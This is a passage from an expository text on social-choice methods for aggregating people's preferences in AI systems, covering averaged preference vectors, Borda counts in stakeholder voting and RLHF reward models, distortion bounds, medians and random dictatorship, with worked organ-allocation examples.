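The equilibrium exists only if the groups are not too far apart. To counter the minority, the majority has to shift its report 25.4 degrees beyond its true vector, on the side away from the minority. If the two true vectors are less than 154.6 degrees apart (180 minus 25.4), the shorter arc from that shifted report to the minority's vector passes through the majority's true vector, so the minority keeps pushing the average in the direction the majority expects. Beyond 154.6 degrees, the shorter arc runs in the opposite direction, and the minority does better by pushing the average that way. The majority then shifts its report to block this, the minority reverses,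 and the reports never settle. The limit falls as the minority grows, from about 174 degrees for a minority of 10% to about 125 degrees for one of 45%, so instability is mainly a danger for groups that are close in size and sharply opposed.

### What the groups need to know

The game requires players to know a good deal. Visitors to the Moral Machine answer 13 questions without knowing how others will answer, and never submit a vector. To isolate the effect of averaging, Feffer and colleagues assume that people report vectors directly. In a real survey, either group could guess wrongly about the other, which would have the following results in the organ example.

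| Reports | Worth of a year of waiting in the final rule | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 0.76 life-years | 29% |
| The minority exaggerates and the majority is honest | 1.28 life-years | 69% |
| Both groups misreport, at the equilibrium | 0.50 life-years | None |
| The majority guards against an exaggeration, but the minority is honest | 0.34 life-years | None |

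The final rule, in the last row, can produce a decision that both groups oppose. Suppose one patient would gain 2 more life-years than another but has waited 5 years less. Both groups would give the organ to the patient who has waited longer, since even the seventy count 5 years of waiting as 2.5 life-years. The final rule counts those 5 years as only 1.7 life-years, so the organ goes to the other patient. Averaging honest vectors could never cause this, because an option that scores higher under every vector also scores higher under their average.

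The claim that the majority wins every dispute therefore depends on both sides knowing enough to find the equilibrium. It may hold for a small committee that revises its weights over several rounds, but it is a poor prediction for an anonymous survey of strangers. The result that averaging rewards lying is more robust. Averaging isn't strategy-proof, meaning that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and a minority needs only a rough idea of the majority's weights to benefit from exaggerating its own.

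### Whether a group has to act as one

The game treats each group as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the results do not require group members to conspire, provided that individuals know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. They reason that whatever is best for a group is best for each of its members, so rational members would separately choose the same reports as a united group. This does not follow, since people with a common aim can still fail to coordinate.

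A more direct argument also supports the conclusion that the majority wins. One person in a hundred can turn the average only slightly, and turns it most by reporting a vector at right angles to it. If the average pointed anywhere other than along the majority's true vector, all 70 people in the majority would report vectors at right angles to the average, on the side of their true vector, and the other 30 could not cancel the effect. The average is therefore stable only when it points along the majority's true vector.

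The 154.6-degree limit, however, does depend on coordination. When the groups are further apart than this, a united minority gains by swinging the average round to the other side. A single member who tried this would move the average by a degree or two, in the wrong direction. If 100 people act separately, the equilibrium holds until the groups are about 179 degrees apart. The game is therefore more stable without collusion, and the majority still wins every dispute.

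### Divided groups and strong feelings

The assumption that each group is uniform can affect the size of the minority's influence, because the average of several different vectors is shorter than any of them. Feffer and colleagues say that the assumption only simplifies the analysis and that the problems would remain without it, which is right as a general warning. Suppose, however, that half of the seventy have vectors 40 degrees to one side of their common direction and half 40 degrees to the other. Their combined contribution to the average falls from 0.7 to 0.54. A united minority at right angles to that common direction would then turn the average by 29.2 degrees instead of 23.2, which is 32.5% of the way towards its own vector and more than its share of the population. A divided minority would lose influence in the same way. The strategic result depends more heavily on the assumption,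 since a divided majority has no single true vector to restore.

Setting every vector to length 1 is also a substantive choice. Noothigattu and colleagues instead averaged the vectors as fitted, so their lengths reflected how consistently each person chose. A 30% minority at right angles to the majority would win 45% of the disputed cases if its vectors were twice as long as the majority's, and 13% if they were half as long. A minority gets less than its proportional share when all vectors have equal length, but the original proposal could give it more or less than it would get in that case. Consistency is a poor reason to change a minority's share, because people who choose less consistently do not necessarily care less. Someone who feels strongly about both life-years and waiting time may waver over a close case that someone indifferent to waiting settles at once.

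Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point against a kidney-exchange project that turned choice probabilities into patients' weights. They write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. The same caution applies to the lengths of their own vectors.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) makes a respectable theoretical case for averaging. It starts from a principle called extended Pareto, which requires that if two separate groups both prefer an option, the combined group must prefer it too. When individual utilities are on a common scale and preferences meet a minor condition on their variety, weighted averages are exactly the rules that satisfy this principle. But the choice of scale already determines how much each person counts, and pairwise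 choices do not reveal which scale is right.

The same gap affects the argument that decisions based on Moral Machine data are ethical because they maximise utility. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers this argument and notes that classical utilitarianism requires the greatest total net expected utility. A record of which outcome people clicked on does not contain that total. Feffer and colleagues' measure does not contain it either, as it counts every disputed case equally. A minority that won only 12.5% of disputes might be content if those were the ones it cared about most, but averaging does nothing to make it more likely to win those disputes.

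### Options that are not symmetric

The percentages for honest reporting also depend on the options being spread evenly in all directions, which patients are not. Suppose that life-years and waiting times are independent and follow bell curves. If both vary equally, the thirty win 29% of the disputed cases, as before. If life-years vary twice as much as waiting times, they win 22%. If waiting times vary twice as much as life-years, they win 38%, well above their share of the population. The averaged rule counts a year of waiting as 0.76 life-years in all three scenarios, but the trade-offs between patients differ.

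So a minority does not always get less than its share under honest averaging. For bell curves like these, a project could restore the symmetry by rescaling each feature to have the same spread and then setting every vector to length 1, which would bring back the minority's shortfall. The equilibrium result is more robust, because a majority that restores its true vector wins every disputed case whichever patients turn up. Symmetry affects only details such as the exact angle at which the equilibrium disappears.

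Researchers have kept the symmetry assumption partly because it simplifies the geometry. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a vector to each country in the Moral Machine data, then tests the vectors on random dilemmas whose 24 features are each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) calls symmetry natural in many practical settings, such as when options are described by independent percentiles. Percentiles are a reasonable approximation of symmetry, but options described by two of them are spread evenly over a square rather than a circle, so some directions are more common than others.

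### Averaging the angles instead

Baharav and colleagues provide the main extension of the result. They extend the agreement formula from pairs to rankings of any number of options and confirm that the ordinary average can leave a minority with nothing when the groups are exactly opposed. They also propose a replacement, the angular mean. An ordinary average minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances to everyone's vectors, while the angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles:

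$$\theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \alpha_i\, \angle(\theta, \theta_i)^2$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of the population whose vector is $\theta_i$.

With two groups, the solution lies exactly $\alpha$ of the way along the arc between them, so a minority of 30% wins 30% of the disputed cases at every angle. In the organ example the change is tiny, and the value of a year of waiting rises from 0.76 to 0.77 life-years. The change is much larger when the groups are 150 degrees apart, where the aggregate turns 45 degrees towards the minority instead of 19. The shortfall that Feffer and colleagues found thus results from one way of averaging, and a single fixed set of weights can avoid it.

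For larger numbers of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that under the angular mean each group agrees with the collective choice on at least its proportional share of all comparisons, again assuming symmetric options. This standard is more lenient than a share of the disputed comparisons, because it also counts those on which everyone agrees. Ordinary averaging meets it for a 30% minority until the two groups are about 146 degrees apart. The standard becomes very weak when each person counts as a separate group. In a kidney-allocation survey of 404 people, each person's proportional share was only one comparison in 404. Ordinary averaging gave even the worst-served participant 134 times that share, but that participant still disagreed with about two thirds of the collective rule's choices.

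In the same data on real preferences, vectors differed by an average of 21 degrees among 137 countries in the Moral Machine, 57 among the kidney participants, and 62 among 19 people connected with a food-donation charity. The ordinary average and the angular mean never differed by more than about 1.2 degrees. By the formula for two groups, a minority of 30% would win 29.8% of the disputed cases at 21 degrees and 28.5% at 57, so it would lose little from honest averaging. The rules gave clearly different results only after Baharav and colleagues reduced each dataset to the two features on which people's angles varied most. In two of the three reduced datasets, ordinary averaging left someone with less than half of their tiny entitlement.

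This is only partly reassuring about the Moral Machine, because each country's vector already summarises its residents' preferences, so the angles between vectors don't capture disagreement within a country. The kidney figures are probably a better guide because they come from individuals, although some of the 57 degrees must come from people answering inconsistently.

### Fitting one model to everyone

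Many projects skip individual vectors and fit a single model to everybody's answers. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether such a model would blend opposing views. They fitted a separate model for each of 197 countries in the Moral Machine data, and one combined model to a sample with 100 answers from every country. They then generated 100 rounds of 100 options each, selecting options that countries would disagree about because preferences over random options were very similar across countries. In each round, every country's model voted for its favourite. The combined model chose the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds. It also distributed satisfaction much less equally than voting rules that aim to give each group its share of decisions over time.

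Chandak and colleagues conclude that a combined model leans towards the most popular view, even with equal samples, rather than merging the countries' views roughly in proportion as one might have hoped. Their experiment is small and did not directly test averaging vectors, but its result is consistent with Feffer and colleagues' analysis.

Pooling also has a fault that actual averaging does not. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that a single model fitted with the standard Bradley–Terry method can rank one option above another although everyone prefers the second. This can happen even when the comparisons point evenly in all directions.

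None of this later work removes the incentive to misreport. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting can be strategy-proof, and the angular mean is also easy to exploit. If the seventy reported honestly, the thirty could report a vector 123 degrees from the majority's instead of their true 36.9. Thirty per cent of 123 is 36.9, so the collective rule would match the minority's true weights, and the thirty would win every disputed case.

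## Borda counts in stakeholder voting and in language-model training

A Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, and the option with the most points wins. With four options, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. The rule uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it doesn't require choosing a scale, as averaging does. But adding or removing an option can change which of the others wins.

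### How the list can decide the winner

If patients A and B are the only candidates for an organ, A wins by 70 points to 30. Suppose that two more patients, B2 and B3, join them. Both have waited 5 years, as B has, but B2 would gain 5.5 life-years and B3 would gain 5, compared with 6 for B. Everyone agrees that B has a better claim than B2, and that B2 has a better claim than B3. With the weights from the organ example, the seventy rank the patients A, B, B2, B3. The thirty put anyone who has waited 5 years ahead of A, so they rank them B, B2, B3, A.

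| Patient | Points from the seventy | Points from the thirty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| B | 140 | 90 | 230 |
| B2 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| B3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The organ now goes to B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A would beat each of the other three by 70 to 30 in a direct vote, which makes A the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to elect the Condorcet winner as a known fault of the Borda count. Averaged weights score each patient separately, so they would still put A ahead of B however many others were waiting.

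Adding only B2 would not have been enough, since A would still beat B by 140 to 130. Extra patients can also help the majority. If they were slightly worse versions of A, A would win by 270 to 90.

A supporter of the Borda count could call B a fair compromise, because everyone ranks B first or second while thirty people rank A last. But the seventy people who rank B second ranked B last when A and B were the only patients. B rose from last place only because the list now includes two patients who everybody thinks have weaker claims than B.

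The seventy can also win the organ back by misreporting. If they all rank B last, B drops to 90 points and A wins with 210 to B2's 200. The thirty could respond by ranking B2 first, which would raise it to 230 and beat A. But the majority can prevent this by keeping A first and varying how its members rank the other three patients, so that each of the three gets about 70 points from the majority. The minority can add at most 90 points to any one of them, for a total of about 160, which is still below A's 210. A well-organised majority therefore wins every such dispute, as it does when people report weights for averaging.

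### A food charity where models vote

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. A donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

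The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients for donated food, but its stakeholders' interests conflicted. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods get less. Sending it where need is greatest means longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the stakeholders decide how to balance these interests. Over a year they worked with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple participating together) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

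Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, based on features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a random-utility model to each person's answers. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule, then saw how it differed from the fitted model and chose one of the two to represent them. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten chose the fitted model and five their own rule. On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for one food pantry employee.

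The two methods could elicit different values from the same person. One of the charity's employees wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers to the paired questions favoured short drives, because those questions made her think of daily operations. She decided that the model based on her answers better reflected what mattered in practice. If she had chosen the one based on her rule, her vote would have favoured poor neighbourhoods instead.

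When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that a stakeholder's influence should depend on their role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, who ran the system, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They chose these weights largely because the staff knew the whole operation. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. The study included only three employees, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with about 3 for a recipient or a volunteer and fewer than 2 for a donor.

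Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The table compares its choices with the dispatchers' actual choices. The Gini index is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation receives them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
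| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are good results for a charity that wanted to spread its food more evenly, though they come from a simulation, not actual deliveries. But they provide little evidence about how well the Borda count handles conflict. The algorithm improved on the dispatchers in both need and distance, so the dispatchers must often have overlooked organisations that were needier and no further away. No group has to compromise for those organisations to be chosen. The study also compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and random choice, so an average of everyone's weights, or a single employee's model, might have done as well.

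The participants did not disagree very sharply either. Every group favoured organisations in greater need and put distance among its top three factors. Staff differed mainly in giving much more weight to travel time and to how long an organisation had gone without a donation. One volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but the vote had not resolved this conflict, and she trusted the charity less. Lee and colleagues leave polarised groups to future work, and suggest that such groups might need public deliberation as well as a vote.

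The system shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-scoring organisations, with each group's average ranking of them, and leaves the final choice to the dispatcher. These recommendations often looked like compromises. They often did not include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could manipulate the system, because each participant's model takes part in many unpredictable decisions, and a false answer that helps in one may do harm in another. This is plausible for someone who wants to help a particular food pantry, but less convincing for a participant with a general aim, such as shorter drives, because exaggerating the weight on distance pushes nearly every decision the same way. Lee and colleagues accept that the question needs testing in practice.

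### The statistical case for the Borda count

*WeBuildAI* uses virtual democracy, in which a program predicts how each person would rank the options in a new case and then combines the predicted rankings by a vote. A food charity, unlike a self-driving car, has time to hold a vote on every case, so it can keep each person's model separate and has to choose a voting rule.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, chose the rule by asking which one is least affected by prediction errors. They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking falls with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order:

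$$\Pr(\text{ranking}) \propto \phi^{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when predictions are less accurate. Researchers usually apply the model when there is one correct ranking that voters perceive imperfectly. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that each voter has their own true ranking, and the only noise is the program's failure to predict it. Unlike pooling and averaging, their argument therefore does not treat disagreement between people as error.

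They prove that if one option is far enough ahead of another in the Borda count of people's true rankings, the Borda count of their predicted rankings will almost certainly put the two in the same order. The chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that no such guarantee holds for rules that adopt the ranking given by head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities are consistent.

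A simple case suggests why. Suppose 70 people rank A just above B in a long list of options, and 30 rank B twenty places above A. A program that orders neighbouring options correctly 60% of the time will predict that only 42 of the 70 prefer A. It will get nearly all of the 30 right, because they rank the two so far apart. B therefore wins the predicted vote by about 58 to 42, although the real majority prefers A. The Borda count picks B with or without these errors, since the 30 give B a lead of 600 points and the 70 give A a lead of only 70.

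This stability is useful to a charity whose models get about one comparison in ten wrong. But the theorem only compares a rule's result on predicted rankings with its result on true rankings. It doesn't establish whether the result on true rankings is good. In the example, the Borda count reliably overrules 70 people because of how many options 30 others place between A and B. That gap of twenty places may reflect how strongly the 30 feel, or only that the list happens to contain many patients of a certain kind.

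Virtual democracy could be used beyond charities. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and names the Borda vote from *WeBuildAI* as one way for the contributors to govern such a system together. The researchers did not test this and ran the systems centrally themselves.

### Kidney exchange with one set of weights

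A project can avoid choosing a voting rule by giving each option a single score based on the whole group's answers. Freedman and colleagues did this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) for a kidney exchange, which arranges swaps between patients whose willing donors do not match them. They turned the public's choices between patients into weights, which the exchange used to break ties.

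Weights based on how often people choose one patient over another reflect some of the disagreement, because a 70 to 30 split produces a smaller gap than a 95 to 5 split. But when the weights break a tie between two equally good sets of swaps that differ in a single patient, the patient with the larger weight wins, however small the gap. In the organ example, A would win every tie against B, and the thirty people who chose B would have no effect on those decisions. Using the weights only to break ties still reduces what dissenters stand to lose, because the exchange settles everything else on other grounds.

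### Reward models as accidental elections

Developers of language models also give each option a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't record, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks the answers by Borda count.

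"Hidden context" means anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's values, income, mood and instructions. The result therefore covers both careless mistakes and conflicts of value.

To see where the Borda count comes from, take one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and let $r(a)$ be the reward model's score for $a$. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that share as $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

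$$L = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a,b)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer $a$, this gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a,b)$$

The right-hand side adds up the shares of people who prefer $a$ to each of the other answers, which gives $a$'s Borda score per voter. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that sum. Adding one half to both sides, to represent comparing $a$ with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines and traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

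Suppose people ask a chatbot how to allocate organs. In answer A it argues for life-years, in answer B it argues for waiting time, and B2 and B3 are clumsier versions of B. If 100 annotators rank the answers as the stakeholders ranked the four patients, B has an average Borda score of 2.3 and A has 2.1. A reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry gives B a reward about 0.27 higher than A's, so it predicts that 57% of people would choose B over A, but only 30% do.

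The next stage of training can magnify that small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{k\,r(a)}$, where $k$ sets how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores. If $k$ is 10 and the language model was equally likely to give A and B before this stage, it will give B about 15 times as often as A afterwards, even though 70% of the annotators preferred A.

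### What the result assumes

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly from the list, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, annotators compare only a tiny sample of the possible answers, and the same network has to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a pooled model can overrule a unanimous preference, which a Borda count never does, because a shared network may fit some comparisons poorly in order to fit the rest. The Borda result therefore describes the goal of training, and real reward models can do worse.

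Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the prediction on an artificial problem in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued numbers below 0.8 at face value. Half the people valued any higher number at twice its size, and the other half valued it at zero. The average value therefore rose all the way to 1, but half the people ranked every number above 0.8 at the bottom. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average.

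The list of answers is much less controlled in language-model training than in a vote on patients. Developers usually generate the answers with a language model, which may produce one argument in a dozen wordings and another only once. Duplicates alone would not reverse the result in the organ example. If annotators were evenly split over B, B2 and B3, B would win only 43% of its comparisons and A would still win 70%. The result reverses only if most people agree that the added versions of B are worse than B, but a language model readily produces such versions too.

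Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer. If A occupies half of that space and the three versions of B share the other half, A moves back ahead, with a weighted score of 0.60 to B's 0.57. The method needs a measure of how similar two answers are, so somebody has to decide whether two arguments for waiting time are the same view in different words.

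A routine step in preparing the data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Training on those labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins all three of its contests, so it comes first and the thirty have no influence. The same opinions from the same 100 people can therefore produce a chatbot that argues for waiting time or one that argues for life-years, depending on whether an engineer removed the minority's labels as noise.

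### Strong preferences and average ones

A Borda count records how many answers a person ranks below a given one, but not how much better they think it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

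If each person could report utilities on a shared scale, a model could learn the average and would recommend mentioning the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that ignoring extreme preferences can be good, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

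Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this ignorance can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that users choose between answers with Bradley–Terry noise. The distortion of a training method is the worst value, over all possible populations, of the ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any choice of answers could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the answers the trained model gives}}$$

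A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of what was possible.

The bounds depend on a number $\beta$, which measures how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. Suppose the seventy get a utility of 0.2 from answer A and none from B, while the thirty get 1 from B and none from A. The averages are 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so B is the better choice. If $\beta$ is 20, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, so A wins 69% of the comparisons and the trained model gives A. The ratio is then 0.30 to 0.14, or about 2.1. If $\beta$ is 2, the seventy often pick B because their preference for A is weak, the thirty rarely pick A, and B wins 55% of the comparisons. More consistent choices can therefore make the pooled data less informative, because weak preferences become harder to distinguish from strong ones.

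The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove for large $\beta$ and unlimited comparisons. Developers normally limit how far the trained model can move from the original so that it continues to write sensibly, and the last column includes that limit.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with a reward model | At least about $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently |
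| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for the mixture of answers that does best in direct comparisons against its strongest rival, without using a reward model. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee much less distortion than Nash learning. When $\beta$ is 5, the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only about 39% of the available utility.

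These worst cases don't show how much utility an ordinary chatbot loses. The measure also adds up different people's utilities on one scale, which assumes that their values are commensurable. The average can be high even when a minority gets nothing. In the example with four answers, Nash learning would choose A every time because A beats each of its rivals, and the thirty would lose every comparison between A and B. Gölz and colleagues call good average utility a minimal requirement.

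When annotators split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or two halves of the population may be strongly opposed. Asking each person a single question cannot distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two answers from each annotator, recorded as coming from the same person, would be enough to work out which kinds of people make up the population and how common each kind is. A developer could then pursue aims other than the highest average, such as favouring an answer that everyone finds fairly good over one that half of them love and half dislike. Part of the loss therefore comes from discarding the record of who gave which answer.

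### When pooling is a reasonable choice

There are good reasons to pool people's answers. A single reward model is simple to build, and it can learn from people who answer too few questions to support a model of their own. Much disagreement is noise, like the wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found in choices between kidney patients, and adding up many answers removes most of its effect. Halpern and colleagues also accept that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. Many prompts ask for things that few people object to morally, such as a clear summary or working code.

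Siththaranjan and colleagues make part of this defence precise. They split each person's utility for an answer into the population's average and that person's departure from it. If the departures are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, a pooled model ranks the answers by average utility. Errors from tiredness and misreading may come close to meeting this condition, since an error on one answer is mostly unrelated to errors on the next.

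A conflict of values usually breaks it, because someone who prefers a waiting-time answer to A will tend to prefer other waiting-time answers to A as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of this pattern in a public set of comparisons where annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, and a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments did so for 52.4%. Pooling the judgments blended the two standards into one that neither set of annotators had been asked to apply, and a model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25.1%.

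Their alternative reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness judgments alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness judgments alone, and 53% when it learned from both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that pooling the judgments is hiding a disagreement, even without knowing who the annotators were. The drop would not show whether the annotators disagreed about values or had received different instructions, as they had here.

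## Medians, lotteries and other rules for dividing decisions between opposed groups

A project that keeps its groups' preferences separate still needs a rule for deciding which group prevails when they disagree. Two theorems limit what any such rule can achieve, but neither describes the main difficulty in the organ example.

### Two impossibility theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first theorem in 1950. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule can always combine their rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put the preferred option higher. Second, no single person's ranking may always decide the result. Third, the collective order of two options may depend only on how people order those two. The Borda count breaks the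 third condition, which is why adding two weaker patients could move the organ from A to B.

Majority voting on each pair meets the conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the stakeholders rank life-years first, then waiting time, then sickness. Another third rank waiting time first, then sickness, then life-years. The rest rank sickness first, then life-years, then waiting time. Two thirds then prefer life-years to waiting time, two thirds prefer waiting time to sickness, and two thirds prefer sickness to life-years.

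In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no one can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. If people may have any ranking and at least three options can win, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's first choice always wins.

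Both theorems apply only when there are at least three options. When the only choice is between patients A and B, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie. The thirty still lose every dispute, so a rule that passes these tests does not guarantee a minority anything.

When there are three or more options, a designer can try to avoid one of the assumptions behind Arrow's theorem or the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that uses ratings on a shared scale, although people can exaggerate their ratings. Neither theorem holds when people's preferences follow certain patterns. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, so a lottery can be strategy-proof without giving one person all the power.

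The table shows how six rules would divide the disputed cases between the seventy and the thirty.

| Rule | How it decides | Minority's share of disputed cases | Can misreporting pay? | Does strength of feeling count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A vote on each case | None | No | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | Uses the middle value of each weight | None | Not for one person, but sometimes for a group | No |
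| Random dictatorship | Uses the preferences of a person drawn by lot | 30% on average | No | No |
| Max-min | Makes the worse-off group as well off as possible | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted Nash product | Multiplies the groups' utilities, giving larger groups more weight | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Taking turns | Gives each group credits in proportion to its size | 30% | Yes | No |

### Medians

Suppose stakeholders disagree only about how many life-years a year of waiting is worth, and each wants the final figure to be as close to their own as possible. Seventy say 0.5 and thirty say 2. If the service uses the median, the middle figure when all 100 are put in order, the result is 0.5. Nobody can gain by lying. Someone whose true figure is above the median leaves it unchanged by naming an even higher one, and can only move it further from their own by naming one below it. The median also wins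 a majority vote against any other figure, so no cycle can arise.

A preference vector contains several weights, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle reported value for each one separately. In the organ example, it gives a weight of 1 per life-year and 0.5 per year of waiting, exactly what the majority reported. If one of the thirty reported a weight of 100 per year of waiting instead of 1, the average weight on waiting would rise by almost 1 and the median would not move. A few people therefore can't change the result by exaggerating, but the thirty have no effect on it when they report honestly either. Feffer and colleagues point out that the median might be worse than averaging because the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest.

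The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. It gives the same result here, because any step away from the majority's vector increases the distance to 70 people's vectors and reduces the distance to at most 30. It isn't generally strategy-proof either.

The coordinate-wise median can also fail when there are more than two groups. If three equal groups each care about a different feature and give the other two zero weight, the median weight on every feature is zero. The collective rule would then score all patients equally, which none of the groups wanted.

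### Drawing a dictator once or for every case

Random dictatorship draws one participant by lot and adopts that person's preferences. There is a 30% chance that the person drawn is one of the thirty, so they can expect to win 30% of the disputed cases, however far apart the groups are. People have no reason to lie about their preferences, because a report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, and an honest report then gives that person exactly what they want. Feffer and colleagues conclude that this solves all the problems they found with averaging.

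They describe a single draw that settles the collective preferences. Over 1,000 disputed cases, this gives the thirty a 30% chance of winning all of them and a 70% chance of winning none. A fresh draw for every case would also give the thirty 300 wins on average, but their total would fall between about 272 and 328 in 95% of runs, so both groups would be likely to win some cases.

Developers can also apply the second version to language models. Halpern and colleagues mention training several models for different groups and drawing one at random to answer each question.

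Feffer and colleagues cite three objections to deciding by lottery. Gibbard complained that such rules leave "too much to chance", and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". Vincent Conitzer and colleagues noted that people may trust their colleagues' preferences more than those of a random member of the population.

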